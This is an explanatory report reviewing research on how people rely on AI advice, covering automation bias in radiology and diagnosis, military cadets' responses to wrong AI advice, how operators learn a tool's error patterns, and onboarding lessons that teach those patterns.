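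The table compares mammograms that had a right suggestion with mammograms that had a wrong one, but it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. The right suggestions probably raised their accuracy, so the harm from wrong suggestions probably accounts for only part of each gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites better evidence of harm from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose diagnoses were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

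The experiment is also a poor model of rare failure because 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez notes is far more than in systems now in clinical use. The radiologists had 12 chances to become suspicious, while someone whose tool errs once in 1,000 cases may work for months without one. If Lyell and Coiera's finding applies here, people might follow a rare wrong suggestion even more readily than Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists did. On the other hand, no patient could come to harm in the experiment, and the radiologists might have been more careful in a clinic. The 45.5% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a rare error in real work.

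Wrong suggestions do less total damage when they are rarer. If very experienced radiologists were right on 82.3% of mammograms with a right suggestion and 45.5% of those with a wrong one, their overall accuracy would be about 71% when 30% of the suggestions were wrong, but almost 82% when only 1% were. A hospital that monitored overall accuracy would hardly notice the errors in the 1% case, although a patient whose mammogram came with a wrong suggestion would be just as likely to have it misread as in the 30% case.

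Researchers use so many errors because a tool that is rarely wrong would produce far too few to measure how people respond. If 27 people each read 50 mammograms, they make 1,350 readings, and a tool that errs once in 1,000 cases would make only one or two errors. Each radiologist would have to read about 1,000 mammograms to encounter one.

Large trials can show the overall effect of a tool with a more realistic error rate, and in breast screening the effect has been good. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two people. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so AI-supported reading does not seem to have found the extra cancers while missing many others. The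 trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. These results are consistent with the findings of Dratsch and colleagues, because people can follow a tool's occasional errors and still do better with it than without it.

### Physicians who had learned to question AI

Radiologists who overlook an error might know too little about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan where this explanation was less likely to apply, because all the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and judging their output critically. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Along with their usual resources, they could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the model's recommendations unchanged. For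 the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians offered unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The first group ranked the correct diagnosis as most likely in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

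The score of 73.3% averages all six cases, so it understates the drop in the three flawed ones. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it must have scored about 62% on the flawed three, a drop of about 23 points. Part of this drop may come from losing good advice, which the trial can't rule out because no group worked without the model. Half of the cases contained errors, so the trial was an even less realistic test of rare failure than the mammography experiment.

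Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians in this trial from the tool's errors, but it may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

People may miss some of these errors for reasons that have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but said it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If people follow any confident adviser when they are unsure, the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship on a colleague's report may have made much the same mistake as the analyst who had asked the chatbot.

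### Does military education help?

Kahn and colleagues compared AI advice with human advice among people much more like those officers. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which they had only 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In each round they first gave their own answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right, so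 about half of it was wrong. They measured mistakes in following AI advice only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not change their answer when AI advice was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The percentages in the last two rows appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the public had an 18.2% chance of following it and cadets had an 8.3% chance. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

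Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, though they accept that they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, and so had better grounds for keeping their own answers. The public scored 52% during practice, when guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. People who are more or less guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's, particularly if the adviser has supposedly been tested extensively, so changing their answer may be quite reasonable.

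The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the cadets' advantage remained. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Someone who can identify 77% of aircraft will get three or fewer right out of five about a third of the time, and someone who guesses will get at least four right nearly a fifth of the time. Adjusting for these scores therefore accounts for only part of any difference in skill.

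The three years between the surveys are another problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but how people respond to advice from "an AI algorithm" could easily depend on what they have seen AI do. Millions of people first used chatbots between 2022 and 2025, and the researchers say that this must explain some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI.

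The researchers' model also gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. But once the model accounted for which group a person belonged to, people with higher scores were not noticeably less likely to follow wrong advice. Cadets may learn something useful that the index does not measure, such as how to make decisions under pressure. West Point may also admit people who are less easily swayed, and fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey. Testing the same cadets before and after a course, alongside others who had not yet taken it, would provide much better evidence.

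One finding suggests that cadets paid attention to how far an adviser deserved trust. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible in general, but it could not have helped the cadets here because the two advisers were wrong equally often.

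### Rejecting advice that is right

In the published figures, people in the aircraft experiment rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The crew of the USS Vincennes also rejected correct advice in 1988, when their combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner and they shot it down. Kahn and colleagues note that people can reject an algorithm even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

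However, the figure of about 45% probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. It seems to count as a rejection every round in which the AI was right and the participant kept the same answer, even if that answer was already right. The public had 1,592 of the easier rounds with AI advice. If the advice was right in half of them (796), the 718 rejections would make up 90% of the rounds with correct advice. Many of these participants must have agreed with the AI from the start.

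The published counts allow a rough correction. If participants' first answers were right as often in the test as during practice, the public would have started with a wrong answer in about 382 of the 796 rounds with right advice. They changed it in 78, or about a fifth. Cadets would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of their 258 such rounds and changed it in 29, or about half. On this estimate, the cadets were better than the public both at resisting wrong advice and at accepting right advice. The estimates would change if people did better or worse in the test than during practice, but they show that the published 45% is a poor measure of distrust. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

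The cadets were also more likely than the public to worry about AI's dangers and less likely to believe that AI is more accurate than people. Yet they did not reject correct advice more often, even on the published figures. A person can apparently be wary of AI in general and still accept a good answer from it.

Physicians may also leave good advice unused. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which some physicians had access to the language model GPT-4 and others used only their usual resources. According to Sánchez, the trial had 50 participants. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions because they contradicted a first impression. Others may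 have asked the model poor questions and so never received good advice. The trial shows that a better tool need not produce better decisions, but it did not test these explanations, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from aversion.

People may also find it safer to reject advice than to follow it. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the results were the same. A missed shipment is also less likely to be discovered than a needless boarding.

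Warnings about a tool's errors can push operators further toward rejecting its reports. In the earlier example, a report has a 5% chance of being wrong, boarding a harmless ship causes 1,000 units of harm, and letting a guilty one escape causes 200. A commander who acts on every such report causes an average of 50 units of harm per report, while one who has heard about hallucinations and rejects every report causes an average of 190. If the warning leads the commander to check reports instead of rejecting them, the harm can be lower than in either case.

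Warnings are most useful when they help an operator tell which answers to doubt. In the earlier set of 1,000 hypothetical cases, the tool made 10 errors in the 980 routine cases and 8 in the 20 unusual ones, while the analyst made 47 errors in the routine cases and 3 in the unusual ones. Following the tool every time produces 18 errors. If a general warning that "AI makes mistakes" leads the analyst to overrule the tool in one case out of ten, chosen more or less at random, the total rises to about 21, because the analyst usually replaces a better judgement with a worse one. If the analyst takes over only in the 20 unusual cases, the total falls to 13, but the analyst must be able to recognise those cases.

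## How much can operators learn about a tool's errors by using it?

Using a tool may be enough to teach an analyst to recognise the cases it gets wrong. The analyst reads an answer, finds out whether it was right, and expects the tool to do about as well on similar cases. For example, someone who has twice caught a chatbot misreading a scanned manifest will probably take more care with the next one.

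Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Use to Oversight* that mental models formed through use can be partial and sometimes inaccurate. Their experiment also suggests that understanding how a tool works is different from knowing when it errs. They asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Some participants first watched a video on how to use the assistant, while others watched one that also explained how it worked. Those who saw the explanation found the assistant easier to use but left more grammatical errors in their letters.

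### Fifty uses without an error

If a tool errs in 1% of cases, the chance that it gets 50 cases in a row right is 0.99^50, or about 60%. An operator who uses it once every working day will therefore probably see no error in the first ten weeks. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 300 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

An operator who sees one error also learns little about where the others are. Suppose that all of this tool's errors occur in one kind of case, such as handwritten documents, which make up 2% of the work, and that the tool gets half of these wrong. In 100 uses, there is a 13% chance (0.98^100) that the operator sees no handwritten documents. The average is two, and an operator who gets exactly two has a one in four chance of seeing the tool get both right, and could then reasonably conclude that it reads handwriting well.

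An operator would probably need to see at least two errors with handwriting before suspecting a pattern:

| Uses | Chance of seeing no errors | Chance of meeting no handwritten documents | Chance of seeing at least two errors with handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 9% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 26% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% | 80% |
| 500 | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 96% |

A real tool will probably also make some errors in ordinary cases, which makes the pattern harder to see. In 100 uses, the hypothetical tool that erred in 10 of 980 routine cases and 8 of 20 unusual ones would make, on average, about one error in routine cases and one in unusual cases. An analyst who remembered only the errors would think they were evenly spread. To see that the tool errs about 40 times as often in unusual cases, the analyst would also have to remember how few cases were unusual.

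These figures assume that the operator always finds out whether the tool was right. If the operator finds out in only one case out of four, they learn the outcome of just 25 out of 100 uses, and the chance that none of those 25 involves handwriting rises from 13% to about 60%.

The outcomes that operators do learn about can also mislead them, because a tool's omissions are harder to detect than its false reports. If forces discover a chatbot's false reports of weapons components but not the components it missed, they may conclude that it exaggerates and trust it more when it describes a cargo as harmless. They could correct this impression by also checking some of the cargoes it described as harmless.

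### Small circles and other patterns

An operator who sees many errors and learns every outcome still has to work out what the errors have in common. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn a tool's *error boundary*, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Participants recruited online played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI system called Marvin classified each one as defective or not.

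For each object, participants could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also press a button that supplied the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. Participants could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn a high score only by learning which ones Marvin got wrong. They received feedback after every round.

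In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One participant first learned not to trust Marvin on small red circles, but kept losing money on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, then made one more mistake on a red one before she realised that Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. By then she had wrongly accepted Marvin's answer on at least five small circles, and most of her mistakes came before about round 45. If small circles had made up only 2% of the objects, five of them would have taken about 250 rounds on average to appear.

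Participants scored higher when Marvin's errors were simple to describe, for example when it failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, rather than two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell as the objects had more visible features, because any of them might have been the one that mattered. The objects in the game had only a few features, whereas a ship's manifest might differ from others in its language, layout, age, type of goods and much else.

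Participants also learned less when Marvin made errors outside the pattern. In versions where Marvin was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and never wrong on the rest, more participants made the right choice as the game went on. In another version, where Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that did not, the share who made the right choice stayed close to half and hardly rose.

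The payoffs may be part of the reason. When Marvin made errors on 15% of the objects outside the pattern, accepting its answers on those objects earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, instead of the 4 cents earned when Marvin was always right about them. Participants who pressed the button every time gave up very little, so they had less reason to look for the pattern. But a real tool is likely to make some errors outside any pattern, and the operator may not be able to tell which errors are part of the pattern.

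The game shows that people can learn a tool's weak points if the errors are frequent and follow a simple rule, and if feedback is immediate. It probably overstates how easy this is, because Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version and left out the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not really trying. They also did not test late or missing feedback. Other evidence is scarce. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI errors, and *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) observes that researchers have typically treated decision-makers as "static recipients" of advice, although decision-makers' mental models change.

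Some errors look random only because the operator cannot see what they have in common. A targeting system that relies on outdated records, for example, will seem to err at random unless it shows how old each record is. Bansal and colleagues give several reasons why errors may seem random, including that the person and the system have access to different information.

They also argue that a slightly less accurate tool can be the better choice if its errors are easier to predict. Suppose one tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, all among the 25 handwritten documents, while another makes 10 errors scattered over all 1,000 cases. An operator can catch every error the first tool makes by carefully checking those 25 documents. The second tool's errors follow no pattern an operator could use, so catching them all would require checking all 1,000 cases.

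### Hard questions and easy ones

Language models are especially difficult to learn about because they can answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same. The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a simple mathematical account of how this can happen. He imagines all possible questions arranged along a line, with similar questions close together. The model knows the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. If two neighbouring known points are at a and b, the expected squared error for a question at x is:

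(x − a)(b − x) ÷ (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap 2 units long it reaches 0.5, and in a gap 8 units long it reaches 2. The user cannot see the known points, so they cannot tell from a good answer to one question whether the next question is close to a known point or in the middle of a long gap.

Users also run into the long gaps more often than they might expect. If gaps of 2 and 8 units alternate, the average gap is 5 units. But the longer gaps take up 80% of the line, so 80% of evenly spread questions fall into them, and the average question lies in a gap of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 units. Gans's account is a theory and does not measure any real model, but it helps explain his conclusion that even sophisticated users may be slow to learn where a tool works when questions can differ in many ways.

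In the meantime, users have to guess which questions are alike, and they often guess as they would about a person. A person who can answer a university physics question can almost certainly do school arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a similar example to introduce the *human generalisation function*, which describes how people change their expectations about one question after seeing a model answer another.

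Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of people judging how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants made an estimate, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions they did not revise it, so the researchers concentrated on pairs more likely to change people's minds.

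The revisions were sometimes wrong. Participants who saw the model Llama-2 70B calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In another case, the model correctly worked out which position a footballer, Claire, was playing after several teammates had swapped places. Participants became more confident that it could answer a nearly identical question about her teammate Alice, but it got that wrong too.

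Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict people's expectations, and used its predictions to score eight larger models on how well their performance matched those expectations. For users who would rely on a model if they thought it had at least a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569. For users who would insist on 99%, it scored lowest, at 0.379, but the highest score was only 0.392.

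At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. Judging by GPT-4's score, they would still give it a little over a 60% chance of success on those questions, about the same as for the smaller models. The score also adjusts for how many errors each model makes, so GPT-4's errors may be slightly harder to anticipate even if a user meets fewer of them. This is a reason to doubt that better models are easier to predict, but it does not show that a high-stakes user should choose a worse one.

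### Sixty decisions with feedback

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested more directly whether people judge AI by what humans find difficult. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right on average and ChatGPT got 82%, but ChatGPT did no better on problems people found easy than on those they found hard.

Other participants then predicted how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on these problems. They expected both to do worse on problems that people found harder, although the effect was about half as strong for ChatGPT. Their expectations of ChatGPT rose more after it succeeded on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell more after it failed on an easy problem than on a hard one. These inferences would be sensible about a person but were misleading about ChatGPT.

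Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether practice corrects such mistakes. They used easy problems, which people solved 78% of the time and the AI 66%, and hard ones, which people solved 23% of the time and the AI again 66%. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or the AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. They then chose who should handle ten more problems of each kind. Among those who had worked with a human-like AI, 34% gave it all the problems and 55% chose the best policy.

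Some of these mistakes may have been bad luck. The AI was only 12 percentage points worse than people on the easy problems, and participants had 30 easy problems to learn from. A participant who gave 15 to the AI and 15 to people would have about a three in ten chance of seeing the AI do at least as well. Participants also never found out how the option they had not chosen would have done.

But luck does not easily explain why the AI's appearance made a difference. When the AI was presented as a "black box", without a name or other human touches, only 15% of participants gave it everything, and 73% chose the best policy. Operators may therefore learn more slowly from a tool that talks like a colleague. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also reports that people expected an AI that was good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Similarly,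 an analyst who sees a chatbot explain uranium enrichment well may expect it to read a cargo list correctly.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) reported an experiment with 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Some saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

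Seeing more errors made people less willing to use the tool. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The average bid was 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

These results do not show that people have stopped judging AI by human standards. Errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than errors on complex ones did. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, errors on simple diagrams also led to lower bids, at least after five errors. The average bid also cannot show whether participants had learned which diagrams the tool failed on. Someone who had seen it fail on simple diagrams might have bid less for those and more for complex ones, which would leave the average unchanged.

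The bids also suggest that people adjusted too little to what they had seen. For someone who cares only about expected winnings, a 27-cent bid for a 50-cent reward implies a 54% chance of success, and a 21-cent bid implies 42%. These implied chances differ by only 12 percentage points, although the tool had succeeded on 90% of the diagrams in one group and 50% in the other. Some caution was reasonable, because ten diagrams are a small sample and participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

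### When the tool changes

What operators learn about a tool's errors can become outdated when the developer updates the tool. Bansal and colleagues describe another of their 2019 studies, in which updating to a more accurate system could make people perform worse. The new version made errors in cases where people had learned to trust the old one. They call an update *backward compatible* if the new version still gets right what the old one got right, and they measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that remain correct.

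Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, all of them with handwritten documents, and its operators have learned to check these documents and catch every error. An update then fixes the problem with handwriting but introduces 10 errors in typed documents. The operators keep checking only the handwritten documents, so they act on all 10 new errors. The tool makes half as many errors as before, but the number that operators act on has risen from zero to 10. A test of backward compatibility might cause little alarm, since 970 of the 980 answers that were right before the update, or about 99%, are still right.

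If the operators had never learned where the old version failed, the same update would have halved the errors they faced. An update can therefore do the most harm to the operators who know their tool best. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers train new versions to avoid errors in cases where users have learned to trust the tool. This might mean giving up some accuracy, and a developer with millions of users cannot know what each has learned.

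Updates to language models now come quickly. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to AFP, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November. An operator who started with the September version and used it once every working day would have asked it about 50 questions before the newer one came out. If the September version erred in 1% of cases, there is a good chance the operator would not yet have seen an error.

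A better version of a tool may also be as uneven as the old one. In Gans's example, doubling the number of known points shortens the gaps from 2 and 8 units to 1 and 4. Errors shrink everywhere, but 80% of questions still fall into the longer gaps, and users still cannot see where those are.

Frequent updates to a tool also limit what operators can learn from outcomes they discover late. The false report about the Chinese ship circulated in spring 2026 but became public only in September. Even if investigators establish which kinds of questions that chatbot tended to get wrong, analysts may by then be using a version that gets different kinds wrong.

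## Can an operator be taught a tool's failure patterns in advance?

Before anyone relies on a new version of a tool, testers can run it on thousands of cases with known answers, work out where it tends to fail, and explain this to the people who will use it. Teaching operators a tool's strengths and failure patterns before they use it for real decisions is called *onboarding*. With good onboarding, an analyst might learn in an hour what would otherwise take hundreds of uses to notice.

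### From a list of errors to a lesson

Suppose a tool reads cargo manifests. Testers give it 1,000 manifests that specialists have already read and mark which of its answers are wrong. They then look for groups of manifests where errors are unusually common and describe each group in words, such as "handwritten manifests". They turn each description into a guideline, such as "if the manifest is handwritten, check the tool's answer against the original". Operators study the guidelines and practise on examples with feedback. Finally, the testers show them other manifests to see whether they can tell which answers to doubt.

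A description of a failure pattern has to name something the operator can see. "Manifests that the tool misreads" would cover every error, but an operator could apply it only after finding out the answer was wrong.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of all the tool's errors that fall inside the pattern. The *error ratio* compares the wrong answers inside the pattern with the right ones:

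coverage = wrong answers inside the pattern ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers inside the pattern ÷ right answers inside the pattern

Suppose the tool makes 40 errors on the 1,000 manifests. Fifty of the manifests are handwritten, and the tool gets 12 of those wrong and 38 right. The pattern's coverage is 12/40, or 30%, and its error ratio is 12/38, or about 0.32. The tool gets 24% of the handwritten manifests wrong, but only about 3% of the others. A lesson about handwritten manifests would still not cover 28 of the 40 errors.

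A pattern can have high coverage or a high error ratio and still be useless. "Long or complicated manifests" might contain 30 of the 40 errors, a coverage of 75%. But if it also contains 600 right answers, its error ratio is only 0.05, and the tool is hardly less reliable there than elsewhere. "Handwritten manifests from one small port" might contain three wrong answers and one right one, an error ratio of 3, but most operators would never see such a manifest.

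The handwriting lesson helps operators spend their time better. If operators can check only 200 of the 1,000 manifests and every check works, one who picks at random will catch about eight errors, while one who checks all 50 handwritten manifests and 150 of the others will catch about 16. But another operator might take the lesson to mean that typed manifests are safe, and check only the handwritten ones. This operator would catch 12 errors, still more than the random checker, with a quarter of the checks. But if the one manifest that leads to a boarding is typed, this operator will not have checked it, whereas the random checker would have had a one in five chance of doing so.

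The minimum error ratio should depend on what is at stake. Stringham and colleagues used 0.5, which means that the tool must be wrong in at least a third of the cases a pattern covers, so the handwriting pattern would not have qualified. They accept that a lower minimum may be right in medicine or for a tool that rarely errs. For a single critical decision, the minimum should depend on when a check is worth the delay. In the earlier ship example, the commander had reason to check any report with more than about a 2.4% chance of being wrong. Handwritten and typed manifests both exceed that level, so the commander should check either kind, and knowing the pattern would not change the decision. If the delay gave the ship an even chance of escaping instead of a 10% chance, a check would be worth making only above about an 11% chance of error. The commander should then check a handwritten manifest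 but act at once on a typed one.

Testers also have to rule out chance. A random group of 50 manifests would contain two errors on average, but about one such group in 20 would contain five or more. The twelve errors in the handwritten manifests are far too many to attribute to chance, although the tool's true error rate on such manifests could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Testers who try 100 ways of grouping the manifests will probably find several patterns that are due to chance, so they should confirm each pattern on fresh cases. Patterns get harder to find as tools improve, because testers need about 1,000 cases to collect 40 errors from a tool that errs 4% of the time, and about 40,000 if it errs 0.1% of the time.

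### Learning from chosen examples

People might remember a pattern better if they work it out for themselves. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested this idea in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, with 150 people who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. Participants could answer each question themselves or let a simulated AI answer it. The questions fell into 11 topics, such as football, politics and music, and the AI was always right on some and always wrong on others.

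Fifty of the participants first worked through nine examples, each from a different topic. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of similar questions, to help them judge how widely the lesson applied. They then wrote the lesson in their own words and could look at these notes during a test of 15 new questions without feedback.

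Of 50 participants, 25 wrote accurate lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question instead of the topic. For example, one lesson said the AI was "good at people" when the real pattern was something narrower, such as musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. The patterns were about as clear as patterns can be, because the AI got every question right in its good topics and every question wrong in its bad ones.

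On average, the lessons made little difference to the test results. Taught participants scored 58.2 and untaught ones 57.6 on a 0-to-100 scale of how closely their answers matched the correct ones. Only the untaught participants could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which put the taught group at some disadvantage. Taught participants who had written accurate lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the taught group. Some of that gap may reflect ability, because people who read carefully enough to find the pattern are probably also better at answering questions about a passage.

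Even an accurate lesson did not reliably lead to the right choice. When participants with accurate lessons let the AI answer, they scored only 53.4%. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so choosing at random when to let it answer would have scored about 47%. Someone who always followed accurate notes would have scored close to 100% on the topics covered by the examples. Mozannar and colleagues observe that participants often did not follow the recommendations they had written for themselves. An analyst could likewise write "check handwritten manifests" and still accept the tool's reading of one when busy.

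### Rules written by software

Since half of the participants had failed to find the lesson, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues built software to write it for them, described in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). The researchers first recorded how people did a task alone and when they relied on the AI. The software then searched for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little.

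Teaching operators how the AI's errors compare with people's is better than teaching them the AI's errors alone. If an AI misreads 30% of photographs taken at night but people misread 50% of them, teaching operators to distrust the AI at night would make the results worse.

A language model then described each group by comparing cases inside it with similar ones outside. One group, for example, consisted of empty highways at night. The model's first description mentioned the highway, the darkness and the weather, but not the lack of traffic. The software then found a photograph of a city street at night with many cars, which fitted much of the description but was outside the group. After more such comparisons, the description specified an uncongested highway.

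In the main experiment, participants decided whether blurred photographs taken from a car showed a traffic light. Each lesson began with a photograph from one of the groups. Participants gave an answer, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read a description of the group with advice on whether to rely on the AI for that group. At the end they repeated any lesson they had got wrong. A second experiment used multiple-choice exam questions and the language model GPT-3.5. In both experiments, some participants also received case-by-case advice on whether to use the AI's answer.

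| | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, advice on individual cases only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and advice on individual cases | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. Only the participants who took them did clearly better than either the person or the AI alone. Everyone had received a card with basic facts about the AI, including its accuracy on several kinds of photograph, so the gain came on top of that information. Another group, which practised with feedback on cases chosen by different software but never saw written descriptions, scored 80.4%. The gap between that and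 the 82.6% scored by those who took the lessons could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show how much the written rules added to the practice.

The lessons had no effect when participants answered exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people, and its explanations often indicated when it was unsure, so participants already had some warning. The accuracy gap matters because a person who correctly doubts the AI's answer may not have a better one.

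Unlike these participants, an operator can often consult someone else. An analyst who doubts a chatbot's reading of a manifest, for example, can ask a cargo specialist. Recognising a doubtful answer is then valuable even if the analyst could not have produced a better one, but a test that measures only the final accuracy of the person and the AI would miss this benefit.

### Was there anything to teach?

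Stringham and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's answers by subject to check whether the lessons had failed with exam questions because the model's errors had no pattern to teach. They found that the errors did have patterns. The model was wrong at least a third of the time in every mathematics subject and in two health subjects that together accounted for 37% of its errors on health questions.

A better model may have fewer failure patterns to teach. Stringham and colleagues also looked at 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one required. For GPT-3.5, five skills had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger model, GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it covered 11.2%. A lesson about that one skill would have been much easier to remember, but it would have missed almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Two old models are not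 enough to establish a trend, and GPT-4o's other errors may have had something in common besides the skill involved. The analysis also left out one kind of problem with an accuracy of 0%, which might have been very useful to teach.

Another possible explanation was that the descriptions were poor. The mathematics problems came with labels, but an organisation's own cases usually will not, so someone has to group them and describe each group. Stringham and colleagues compared several automatic methods of doing this and had a language model rate how well the resulting descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Giving GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common produced average ratings close to 4 in several of the tests, while Mozannar and colleagues' software averaged 3.25 at best.

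For questions on abstract algebra, GPT-4o's description included topics an operator could look for, such as cyclic groups. The other software's description mentioned complex problem-solving and logical reasoning, which could apply to almost any hard question. Stringham and colleagues also set this software to consider only groups that made up 3% to 20% of the cases. If handwritten documents were 2% of the work, as in an earlier example, it would not have reported them as a separate group.

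### Eighteen out of twenty

The last possibility was that the earlier participants might have learned something the accuracy figures did not show. Stringham and colleagues therefore recruited 20 people, a mix of doctoral students in language processing and their friends. For each of 20 exam questions, they said whether they would use GPT-3.5, would not use it, or were uncertain, without answering the question themselves. They then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, practised with feedback, and went through the same 20 questions again.

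Eighteen of the 20 participants did better after the lesson than before it. The average gain was 20 percentage points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it. Unlike the West Point study, this study tested the same people both times, so differences in ability between groups cannot explain the gain.

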